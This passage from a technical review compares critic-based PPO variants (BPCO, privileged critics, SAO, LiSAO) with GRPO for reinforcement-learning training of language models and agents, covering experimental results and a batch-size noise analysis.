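*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took a simpler approach, using ordinary PPO with $\lambda=1$, no KL penalty and no critic pretraining. Its 32-billion-parameter model started from the same base model as DeepSeek's GRPO-trained R1-Zero-Qwen-32B. It scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 92.2% on MATH-500, compared with 47.0% and 91.6% for DeepSeek's model, and needed a tenth as many training steps.

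These scores are practically equal, since 1.1 points on AIME is a third of a question. The two teams also used different training data, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues added a final stage on about 13,000 especially hard problems. Their result shows that PPO can match a strong GRPO model, but not how much the critic contributed. They sampled 64 responses per prompt, and with $\lambda=1$ even a flat critic gives almost the same advantages as a group mean.

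They also compared $\lambda=1$ with $\lambda=0.95$. With $\lambda=1$, the training reward rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.8. With $\lambda=0.95$, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response lengths became unstable.

### BPCO: repairing the critic one part at a time

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, developed BPCO, which needs only one response per prompt. All three had worked on DPPO, and they reused its stability test. In this test, a sound method should reach an almost perfect training reward on 1,460 solvable problems. They also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 to check for overfitting.

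With PPO's usual clipping and $\lambda=1$, the training reward rose and then collapsed. DPPO's limit made training stable, but reducing $\lambda$ to 0.99 made it unstable again. Qi and colleagues kept $\lambda=0.99$ for the next steps because bootstrapping exposes the policy to the critic's errors, so they could see whether a repair worked.

**Bounded values.** A critic usually outputs any number at all, although an average of rewards between 0 and 1 must also lie between 0 and 1. The unbounded critic did predict values outside this range. BPCO converts the critic's raw output $z$ into a valid prediction:

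$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\Big)$$

For rewards of 0 or 1, a raw output of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.90 and 30 becomes 0.99. With this change, the training reward approached 1 even at $\lambda=0.99$.

As in VC-PPO, the critic learns from the observed final reward, with $\lambda=1$. This made training more stable and faster than bootstrapped targets did. High explained variance normally indicates an accurate critic, but it was misleading with bootstrapped targets. The critic soon explained almost all the variance in those targets, mostly because they contained its own earlier predictions.

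**No batch normalization of advantages.** Many PPO programs subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose the policy solves every problem 99% of the time and the critic correctly predicts 0.99. A correct response gets an advantage of +0.01 and a wrong one −0.99. Their standard deviation is about 0.1, so normalizing turns them into about +0.1 and −10. Qi and colleagues argue that updates should become smaller as the policy approaches perfection, and that normalization prevents this. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same but reduced overfitting on AIME.

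Their explanation may be incomplete. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, point out that AdamW, a common optimizer, makes updates nearly independent of the gradient's overall size. Training with AdamW therefore undoes much of the shrinking that BPCO tries to preserve. But normalization also subtracts the mean, which can turn a small positive advantage negative. Batch normalization isn't always harmful, since the Open-Reasoner-Zero models trained stably with it.

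The policy never sees the correct answer during training, but the critic can, because developers discard the critic afterwards. With the answer, the critic explained more of the variance in rewards, and the training reward rose faster. Accuracy on AIME also rose faster but peaked earlier, which suggests overfitting to the small dataset.

With a fixed policy $\lambda$ of 0.99, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME accuracy fell after an early peak. With $\lambda=1$, it trained more slowly, but its AIME accuracy did not fall. The length-adaptive rule with $\alpha=0.4$ gave the best compromise between training speed and AIME accuracy.

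### One response per prompt against sixteen

Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO used 16 responses per prompt and a sixteenth as many prompts, so both methods trained on the same number of responses. They also included a critic baseline with decoupled GAE and the length-adaptive rule, but with unbounded values and batch normalization. All three methods used DPPO's limit on policy changes. This comparison is much cleaner than VAPO's because it holds the policy objective fixed.

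| Model | Task | BPCO compared with Dr. GRPO | BPCO compared with the critic baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,300 mathematics problems | Better | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | About 17,000 mathematics problems | About equal | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | The same problems | Better | Better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Open-ended prompts with rubrics | Faster, similar final reward | Faster, slightly higher final reward |

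Qi and colleagues report these results as training curves, so the table gives only the direction of each difference. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the critic baseline stopped improving on AIME after about 100 steps, which suggests that the earlier repairs are not always enough.

They repeated some of the ablations on the 40,300 problems, starting from a version of BPCO whose critic saw the answers. Removing the value bound slowed training and lowered AIME accuracy. Restoring batch normalization made only a modest difference, perhaps because the policy was still far from perfect. On this larger dataset, showing the critic the answers improved AIME accuracy without the earlier overfitting. Full solutions also helped a little, although only 7,300 of the problems had them.

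In the rubric task, which is the closest to RLHF, another language model scored each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Showing these criteria to the critic improved its predictions but not the policy. BPCO also requires a known reward range, which a rubric has. Scores from a preference reward model have no fixed limits, so developers would have to impose a range before using BPCO for ordinary RLHF.

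The comparison matches the number of responses, but Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the computation and memory BPCO needs for its second network. BPCO also covers 16 times as many prompts per batch, which could help even without a good critic. In the earlier Arena-Hard comparison, single-response REINFORCE++, which has no critic, performed about as well as GRPO. Including a single-response method without a critic here would have shown how much of BPCO's advantage came from covering more prompts. Coverage can't explain all of it, because the critic baseline covered just as many prompts and did worse than BPCO. VAPO, by contrast, gained 5 points by using fewer prompts and sampling more responses to each.

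Qi and colleagues also chose BPCO's components through a series of experiments, and included Dr. GRPO only in the final comparison. A group size of 16 is reasonable, but other sizes might have worked better on some of these tasks.

### What a critic may see

BPCO's use of reference answers is an example of a *privileged critic*, which receives information that the policy does not have. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, set out when this is safe. If $z$ is the extra information, the baseline $V(s_t,z)$ adds no bias at $\lambda=1$ as long as $z$ is independent of the next token $y_t$, given the text so far:

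$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\;\big|\;s_t\big]=0$$

A reference answer satisfies this condition, as do other responses to the same prompt and their rewards. The response's own later tokens and final reward do not, because they depend on $y_t$.

An exact critic would gain nothing from the information the condition allows in these cases. The correct answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, and the other responses are independent samples from the same policy, so neither changes the true chance of success from a given point. But a real critic has limited ability, so the information can help. To judge a half-finished Sudoku without the solution, it would have to solve much of the puzzle, whereas with the solution it only has to compare the two grids.

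Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with a group mean, an ordinary critic or a privileged critic. Both critics used $\lambda=1$, so they could affect training only by reducing noise. The privileged critic produced the highest training reward on all three kinds of task:

- On Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles, the ordinary critic also beat the group mean, and showing the critic the answer added a smaller gain.
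- On CodeIO, where the policy predicts a program's input or output, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean. A critic that saw the other three responses and their rewards did better than both.
- On Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn, the ordinary critic did worst. Showing it the solved grid produced the largest improvement.

These rewards, averaged over two or three runs, were measured on the training tasks, so they do not show whether the policies also improved on new problems. The methods used equal numbers of responses, but the critics required extra GPUs. On Reasoning Gym with groups of eight, the group mean used 16 GPUs and each critic method used 32. The difference was also 16 GPUs on the other two tasks.

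A poorly trained critic can be a worse baseline than a group mean, especially early in training. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore propose TETHER, which mixes RLOO's leave-one-out baseline $b$ with the prediction of an ordinary critic:

$$(1-\rho)\,b+\rho\,V(s_t)$$

Training starts at $\rho=0$, which is plain RLOO. After each batch, the program calculates the $\rho$ that would have best predicted the rewards and uses a running average of these values for the next batch. Fitting $\rho$ on earlier batches keeps the baseline independent of the responses it is used to evaluate. If the other responses have an average reward of 0.5, the critic predicts 0.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the baseline is 0.62.

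TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and formal proofs, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku. The fitted $\rho$ was highest on Sudoku, even though the ordinary critic did worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor critic held the policy back early in training, and that its predictions improved too late to undo this.

### How much bootstrapping to keep

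All of these methods train the critic on observed rewards. The teams disagree about how much the policy should bootstrap, perhaps partly because their experiments changed different things. In PPO code that uses one $\lambda$ for both the critic and the policy, reducing it to 0.95 damages the critic's training as well as the policy's advantages. VC-PPO changed only the policy's $\lambda$, with a pretrained critic, and some bootstrapping helped. In Hu, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, PPO did worse at 0.95, but the critic was not pretrained.

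Most experiments also compared $\lambda=1$ only with much smaller values, such as 0.95, so they could not show whether a value just below 1 works better. Venkatraman and colleagues tried 0.999888, which gives the final surprise a weight of 0.4 at the first token of an 8,192-token response. On Reasoning Gym, this setting clearly outperformed $\lambda=1$ with both the ordinary and the privileged critic, averaged over two runs.

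This matters for the bandit argument because a group mean cannot bootstrap. When the policy improves with $\lambda<1$, its updates use the critic's predictions at intermediate tokens, so those predictions must contain some useful information about which parts of the response mattered. In BPCO's stability test, for example, a policy $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems faster than $\lambda=1$, even though it almost entirely cuts early tokens off from the final reward in long responses. But the policy in that test generated about 1,000 responses to each problem over the full run, which made the critic's task far easier than if it had seen most problems only a few times.

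## SAO and GLM-5.2: agents that act over many turns

In nearly all the experiments so far, the policy wrote all the text between the prompt and the reward. When an agent calls a tool, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, the tool's output becomes part of that text. The agent reads the output and decides what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times before it receives a score. Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 on such tasks with a critic and a single rollout per task, using a method called SAO, which Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

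### A whole episode as one action

Let $a_t$ be the tokens that the policy writes, $s_t$ the text before each of them, $o_i$ the tool outputs and $h_i$ the history when the tool runs. The probability of an episode $\tau$ is

$$P_\theta(\tau\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\prod_i P_{\mathrm{env}}(o_i\mid h_i)$$

The second product does not contain the model's weights, so it drops out of the gradient:

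$$\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau\mid x)=\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

REINFORCE still works on a whole episode. The trainer sums the log-probability gradients of the model's tokens, leaving out the tool's tokens, and multiplies the sum by $R-b$. As *GEM* (2025) points out, applying GRPO to agents this way turns a multi-turn task back into a contextual bandit.

But the policy no longer fully controls the episode. Suppose an agent searches a shop for a product, and the results page lists it with probability 0.6, however the agent words the query. The agent then buys the right product with probability 0.9 if the page lists it and 0.1 if not, so its average success rate is 0.58. The table shows the variance of the advantage estimates for the two turns.

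| Turn | Prompt-only baseline | Exact critic, λ = 1 | Exact critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Choice of product | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

As in the two-token example, an exact critic reduces the noise in the second turn's advantage, here because its input includes the results page. Unlike in that example, some noise remains in the first turn's advantage even at $\lambda=0$. The query's true advantage is zero, but its estimated advantage is +0.32 or −0.48, depending on which page comes back.

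*Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, the gradient noise at one step with exact values has two parts, one from the policy's choice and one from the tool's reply. The second part is zero if the same call always returns the same output and reward. Python code that adds two numbers meets this condition, so calling a tool does not by itself make the environment random. With such tools, the policy's tokens still determine the whole episode, and the one-step reduction stays exact.

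Long episodes make training harder even when the tools are predictable. VinePPO could sample new endings from the middle of a solution because the state was only text. An agent may have edited files or put something in a shopping basket, and the trainer would have to restore that state before sampling each new ending. This is possible in some simulators but not on a live website. Sampling the endings would also take a lot of compute. An episode in ALFWorld, a simulated household, can take 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, so nine endings per step would mean up to 450 partial episodes for each complete one.

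Episodes also vary widely in length, and GRPO cannot compute an advantage until every rollout in a group has finished. If seven attempts at fixing a bug take ten minutes and the eighth takes an hour, the first seven have to wait. In asynchronous training, which generates rollouts and updates the policy at the same time, the policy keeps changing while they wait, so they become more off-policy.

### Credit for each turn

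*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compromises by treating each response as a single action, as a bandit method would, but the series of turns as an MDP. Its critic makes one prediction per turn, after reading the latest tool output and before the policy responds. Every token in the response then receives the same advantage, and GAE's $\lambda$ applies per turn. At the paper's preferred setting of 0.9, the TD error at the final turn still has a weight of about 0.39 on the first turn of a ten-turn episode (ignoring the small discount). If the same $\lambda$ applied per token, the weight would fall to nearly zero within a single long response.

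The experiments used WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. GRPO crashed in both Sokoban runs and one of three WebShop runs, while token-level PPO did not crash. Turn-level PPO scored higher than token-level PPO in all five settings, by 0.36 and 0.84 reward points on Sokoban but only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop. In the two WebShop runs where GRPO did not crash, turn-level PPO scored 0.02 and 0.03 points higher than GRPO.

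To find out why GRPO crashed, Li, Zhou and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation, removed the KL penalty, and sampled fewer rollouts for more questions. The last change delayed the crash, and the others hardly helped. The researchers attribute the crash to giving every turn the same advantage and to the high variance of group estimates, which they expect to be worse in changing or partly hidden environments. In Sokoban, each move has a fixed result and the whole board is visible, so unpredictable observations can't explain the crashes there. The models were small, at 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

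Individual turns can be credited without a critic. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduce one way to do this, GiGPO, in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. Several attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same results page. After the rollouts are complete, GiGPO finds these repeated states and compares the actions the policy took from each one. For each action, it discounts the later reward, subtracts the average for that state, and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole episode.

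Suppose one episode reaches a results page, opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right product and buys it. Another episode reaches the same page, clicks "next" and fails. If the discount is 0.95 per step and the purchase comes one step after opening the right product, the comparison looks like this:

| Action on the results page | Steps until the reward | Discounted reward | Advantage within the state |
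|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right product | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the wrong product | 3 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Click "next" | – | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is sensible, but the wrong product still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from its mistake. *PGPO* (2026) notes that GiGPO's credit for a step still depends on how that step's own episode ended. *GAGPO* (2026) instead uses averages over repeated states as value estimates and computes GAE-style advantages from them, which lets credit pass between turns without a critic.

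Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, with three random seeds per method. The success rates were:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, no division by standard deviation | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 to 13 points without extra rollouts, and its additional calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. This is strong evidence that whole-episode advantages waste information. The results don't show whether a critic could recover it, because all the methods used the same hyperparameters and PPO usually needs its own tuning.

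GiGPO also relies on repeated states and reduces to GRPO without them. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the step-level groups contained at least two visits to the same state, but an agent that edits a large codebase will rarely produce exactly the same files twice.

### How SAO trains on one rollout per task

SAO samples one rollout per task and adds it to the training data as soon as it finishes. Without a group to compare it with, the method needs another baseline, and Hou and colleagues use a critic that predicts a value at every token the policy writes. They changed its training in several ways:

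- The critic gets two updates for every policy update, so that its predictions keep up with the changing policy.
- Its attention layers stay frozen. In early experiments the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mainly because of these layers, so only the expert layers are trained during reinforcement learning.
- It starts from large-scale pretraining on value prediction. Hou and colleagues call this essential, but they don't report how SAO performs without it.

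SAO also changes GAE so that it skips the tool's output. Ordinary GAE would compute a surprise at every token of a log file, although the policy wrote none of them. SAO jumps from the last token of one action to the first token of the next:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s_{\text{next}})-V(s_{\text{last}})$$

Here $s_{\text{last}}$ is the text before the last token of the first action, and $s_{\text{next}}$ is the text before the first token of the next action, including the tool's output.

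Hou and colleagues overstate the benefit when they argue that this filters out the randomness of the environment, because $V(s_{\text{next}})$ still depends on what the tool returned. In the shopping example, the query would still receive +0.32 or −0.48. A more certain benefit is that tool tokens no longer count as steps. With $\lambda=0.999$, a 5,000-token log file would otherwise reduce the weight of every later surprise to 0.7% of its value.

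The policy uses VAPO's length-adaptive $\lambda$, but with $\alpha=1.5$ instead of 0.05. The final surprise then keeps about half its weight in the first token's advantage, so SAO relies much less on bootstrapping than VAPO. SAO handles stale samples by masking any token whose probability ratio falls outside a fixed range, much as IcePop does.

### SAO against GRPO

Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each batch contained 128 rollouts, with one rollout for each of 128 tasks under SAO and eight for each of 16 tasks under GRPO. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the agent could take up to 300 turns. The model solved 23.0% of the problems before reinforcement learning, 27.0% after GRPO with the same ratio masking as SAO, and 29.8% after SAO. SAO's lead over GRPO is 14 problems, and each score has a standard error of about two percentage points,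 so this result alone is only suggestive.

The mathematics results are more consistent. The model could run Python code while it worked, so these were also multi-turn tasks. SAO scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 93.5% for GRPO with masking, and led by 4.0 to 4.3 points on three other tests. The two methods performed about equally for the first 400 training steps and then diverged.

The ablations show how much this lead depends on the details of the critic:

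| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO with one critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO with the critic's attention layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| GRPO with ratio masking | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| VAPO without ratio masking | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| One rollout per task, running-mean baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |

SAO did worse than GRPO on one of the tests when either of the two critic changes was undone. A critic therefore has to be trained well to beat a group mean here, and GRPO needs neither change.

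Ratio masking mattered at least as much for stability. GRPO trained stably with masking but collapsed after about 160 steps without it. VAPO, which has a critic, collapsed after about 90 steps without masking. Li, Zhou and colleagues did not try such a mask, which might have prevented the GRPO crashes in their experiments.

The running-mean method also covers 128 tasks per batch, so its poor scores show that covering more tasks does not by itself explain SAO's results. But its baseline was weak because it averaged the last eight rewards for the same task, and with one rollout at a time these came from earlier and usually worse versions of the policy. The mean reward of the current batch, which single-response REINFORCE++ uses, would have been a fairer baseline.

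Hou and colleagues also simulated learning from user feedback. Users usually give feedback on only one response to each request, which rules out GRPO. In the simulation, a language model judged the responses, and the preferred writing style changed twice during training. SAO adapted faster than a method that used the mean of the last 128 rewards.

SAO's comparison of token-level and turn-level critics seems to contradict Turn-PPO, but it is a poor test of Turn-PPO's approach. After 400 steps, SAO scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 with a token-level critic, and 85.8% and 87.3% with two turn-level versions. Turn-PPO's critic makes its prediction before the policy responds, whereas SAO's turn-level versions compute a turn's value from tokens in the response. That value therefore already reflects the action it is meant to help evaluate. If the critic were exact and used only the final token, subtracting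 this value would remove nearly all the useful signal. The turn-level versions still learned something, perhaps because their critics were inexact.

All of these comparisons use the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token, and Hou and colleagues report no comparison with GRPO at that size. GLM-5.2's training shows that SAO can work at that scale, but not that GRPO would have done worse.

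### Starting without a pretrained critic

Zhipu has not published SAO's pretrained critic or the data behind it. Bai and colleagues, who work at the Chinese retailer JD.com, therefore built a version called LiSAO, whose critic starts as a copy of the policy with a new output layer. They trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on mathematics problems, either in a single response or with a Python interpreter. They then measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026:

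| Task and training step | GRPO | LiSAO | Li2SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response, step 100 | 35.1 | 25.2 | 42.5 |
| Single response, step 500 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| With Python, step 100 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 52.2 |
| With Python, step 500 | 61.8 | 63.2 | 64.6 |

GRPO finished ahead of LiSAO on single responses and behind it on tool use, though the final differences amount to only one or two of the 90 questions. This pattern would fit a critic helping more when an episode contains several distinct decisions. But LiSAO also used ratio masking, while GRPO used ordinary clipping, which makes GRPO's loss on tool use harder to attribute to its lack of a critic. The same difference makes its win on single responses more impressive.

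LiSAO started slowly on both tasks. When policy training began at step 10, its critic predicted rewards much worse than a constant would have. The critic matched a constant by about step 30 on single responses and step 36 on tool use. But an untrained critic can't fully explain why LiSAO's training accuracy fell behind GRPO's on single responses, because that happened only after about step 50.

Bai and colleagues' own method, Li2SAO, begins with groups of eight responses per question. The policy learns from GRPO's advantages while the critic learns to predict each response's reward minus the group's mean. This stops the critic from reducing its loss merely by recognizing which questions are easy or hard. The critic trains only on groups with mixed outcomes, and mostly on the parts of responses after they diverge. An extra loss trains it to rank successful responses above failed ones.

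Once the critic does this reliably, training switches permanently to one rollout per task and token-level GAE. The switch came around step 140 on both tasks. From then on, the critic has to predict the reward without the group mean subtracted, so its first predictions may be too low on easy questions. Ranking responses correctly also does not guarantee that its values are accurate enough for bootstrapping.

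Single rollouts also saved time, even with a second network to train. On eight GPUs, 500 steps of tool-use training took 48.7 hours with GRPO and 35.5 with LiSAO when both used four GPUs for sampling. Moving two more GPUs to sampling cut GRPO's time to 39.6 hours, so much of the gap came from how the hardware was divided. GRPO's samples were also staler on average. When Li2SAO switched from groups to single rollouts, its samples became much fresher, which supports the claim that waiting for the slowest rollout in a group makes the others stale.

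Bai and colleagues then trained two 30-billion-parameter models, one general and one for coding, to fix software problems with up to 300 turns per task. On SWE-Bench Verified, the general model solved 24.6% with GRPO, 25.4% with LiSAO and 27.2% with Li2SAO. The coding model solved 52.8%, 53.2% and 54.2%. With GSPO, which has no critic, the models solved 25.8% and 53.6%, slightly more than with LiSAO. LiSAO's advantage on agentic tasks was therefore specific to the comparison with GRPO, and on these software problems it was no larger than the gain from changing GRPO's probability ratio, as GSPO does.

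## Scale AI's matched comparison of PPO and GRPO

SAO beat GRPO with 128 rollouts per update, but GRPO might have caught up at 512 or 2,048. A larger batch reduces noise but not a critic's bias, so which method is better can depend on the batch size. Most of the experiments so far used a single batch size, but Wei and colleagues at Scale AI varied it widely in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

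In each comparison, PPO and GRPO start from the same policy, train on the same number of rollouts per update, and maximize the same objective, which uses IcePop's mask to drop tokens with extreme probability ratios. The methods differ in how they compute advantages and how they spread a batch over prompts. GRPO usually samples 16 rollouts per prompt, and PPO samples one.

PPO's critic learns from the actual final rewards, and the policy uses VAPO's length-adaptive $\lambda$. Wei and colleagues tried three values of its parameter $\alpha$. At the first action of a long episode, the final reward has a direct weight of 0.000045 with $\alpha=0.1$ (heavy bootstrapping), 0.14 with $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.51 with $\alpha=1.5$ (light bootstrapping).

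| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Network with two layers of 64 units | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Episode | 5, 25 or 200 actions | One response of up to 4,096 tokens | Up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens |
| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates per run | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

### Alignment and noise scale

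Wei and colleagues explain why batch size matters by looking only at the gradient's direction, because optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore its length. Including each response in its own baseline, as GRPO does, only shortens the gradient, so it does no harm by this measure.

Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\hat g$ the estimate from one rollout. Two numbers describe a method:

$$c=\cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\,g\big),\qquad \nu=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}$$

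The *alignment* $c$ is 1 if the average estimate points in the same direction as the true gradient and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The *noise scale* $\nu$ measures the scatter of individual estimates relative to the squared length of their average. It extends a measure from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) to biased estimates.

Now average the estimates from $B$ rollouts. The part of this batch gradient that points along $g$ has an average length of $c\,\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|$, whatever the batch size. The noise makes the whole vector longer, with an average squared length of $\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2(1+\nu/B)$. Dividing the useful part by the total length gives

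$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B,\,g)\big]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

This is an approximation because the length varies from batch to batch. When $B$ is much smaller than $\nu$, noise dominates, and quadrupling the batch roughly doubles the cosine. At $B=\nu$, the cosine reaches 71% of $c$. As $B$ increases further, the cosine rises slowly towards $c$ but can't exceed it.

Suppose that PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=500$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=2{,}000$. These values are invented, but they show the trade a bootstrapping critic makes. Let $q=(c_{\text{PPO}}/c_{\text{GRPO}})^2$, which is 0.64 here. Setting the two expected cosines equal and solving for $B$ shows where the curves cross:

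$$B^*=\frac{q\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-q}=\frac{0.64\times2{,}000-500}{1-0.64}\approx2{,}167$$

| Rollouts per update | PPO's expected cosine | GRPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 2,167 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 8,192 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 65,536 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Less bootstrapping moves the crossover to a larger batch. If PPO had $c=0.98$ and $\nu=1{,}500$, the curves would cross at about 10,600 rollouts, where both cosines are 0.92, and GRPO's lead at larger batches would be too small to notice in most training runs. At $\lambda=1$, the critic is only a baseline, and PPO's alignment is essentially 1, like that of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The curves then never cross, and the less noisy method stays ahead by a margin that shrinks to zero as the batch grows.

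GRPO's noise also depends on how it divides the batch between prompts and rollouts per prompt. In *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues split this noise into noise between prompts and noise within them. No baseline removes the noise between prompts, so using one rollout per prompt could help PPO just by covering more prompts. Wei and colleagues checked this in HalfCheetah, one of their control tasks, and found that giving PPO 16 rollouts per start state instead of one changed its cosine by no more than 0.01. Sixteen was also a reasonable group size for GRPO, since at 4,096 rollouts no other size they tried improved its cosine by more than 0.015 in any setting they checked.

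### Why longer episodes are noisier

The bandit and token-level formulations have the same expected gradient, however many tokens a response contains. The noise around that gradient does depend on the number of tokens. Write $X_t=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the contribution of action $t$ and $H$ for the number of actions, or *horizon*. Without a baseline, REINFORCE's estimate from one episode is

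$$\hat g=r\,\sum_{t=1}^{H}X_t$$

For a given history, $X_t$ averages to zero, by the identity that makes baselines unbiased. It is therefore uncorrelated with every earlier $X_j$, and the squared lengths add up as they do in a random walk:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{H}X_t\Big\|^2=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\|X_t\|^2\le CH$$

Here $C$ is the largest average squared length at any step. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, multiplying by it can't increase the total, so the variance is at most $CH$ and the noise scale is at most $CH/\|g\|^2-1$. In robot tasks that add up a reward at every step, the total reward can grow with $H$, so its square adds a factor of $H^2$ and the variance bound grows as $H^3$.

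If both noise scales in the invented example grew tenfold, the crossover would move from 2,167 to about 21,700 rollouts. But the bound is only an upper limit, and it doesn't cover group baselines or bootstrapped advantages. GRPO's measured noise scale rose with the horizon, but not in proportion. With 5, 25 and 200 actions, it was 13, 447 and 533 in Pendulum, the simpler control task, and 144, 1,949 and 4,032 in HalfCheetah. It grew more than tenfold in both tasks between 5 and 25 actions, but between 25 and 200 it grew by about a fifth in Pendulum and roughly doubled in HalfCheetah. The Pendulum figures come from policies trained with different batch sizes, so the changes between them are harder to interpret.

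### Pendulum and HalfCheetah

In Pendulum, the policy applies torque to a hinged rod to swing it up and balance it. In HalfCheetah, it sets six controls of a simulated two-dimensional runner. Both environments normally give a reward at every step, but Wei and colleagues gave the policy only the total at the end, to imitate an outcome reward. They used Dr. GRPO's advantages for the main comparison and counted a method as ahead only if its lead exceeded twice the standard error of the difference.

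The table gives the batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead, or from which PPO no longer led and the two ended level.

| Task | Against PPO, α = 0.1 | Against PPO, α = 0.5 | Against PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
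| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

GRPO finished ahead of heavily bootstrapped PPO in five of the six tasks, but won only six of the twelve comparisons with PPO versions that bootstrapped less. Longer episodes delayed GRPO in nearly every column, as did the harder task, HalfCheetah. However, HalfCheetah and Pendulum differ in too many ways to attribute the delay on HalfCheetah to any one property.

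Wei and colleagues also ran PPO with $\lambda=1$ on these tasks. At every batch size, its mean score was within 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the score for PPO with $\alpha=1.5$. The light bootstrapping at $\alpha=1.5$ therefore added almost nothing here, and the critic helped mainly as a baseline that changes from action to action. This is compatible with the bandit view of the objective, since a critic at $\lambda=1$ doesn't change the expected gradient. But it counts against the further claim that a better baseline isn't worth having.

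But the critic in these control tasks received the reward collected before each action as an input, which few language tasks could provide. Suppose an episode finishes with a score of 0.7, of which 0.3 came before the action in question, and the critic predicts another 0.35. Its baseline is 0.65, so the action's advantage is 0.05. With a group mean of 0.5 as the baseline, the same action's advantage is 0.2, partly because of rewards it could not have caused. A half-written proof has no running score, so the control results may well overstate how much a critic helps in language tasks.

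In the control tasks, GRPO's division by the standard deviation made almost no difference except in Pendulum with 25 actions, where it hurt GRPO's performance. Some start states in that task led to nearly identical scores, and the spread of scores within a group came to vary by a factor of more than 600 from group to group. The division gave the uninformative groups with nearly identical scores as much weight as the rest. With 0/1 rewards and groups of up to 16, the standard deviation of a group containing both rewards can't fall below 0.24, which limits this problem, but scores from preference reward models have no such minimum.

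### Do better gradients mean better policies?

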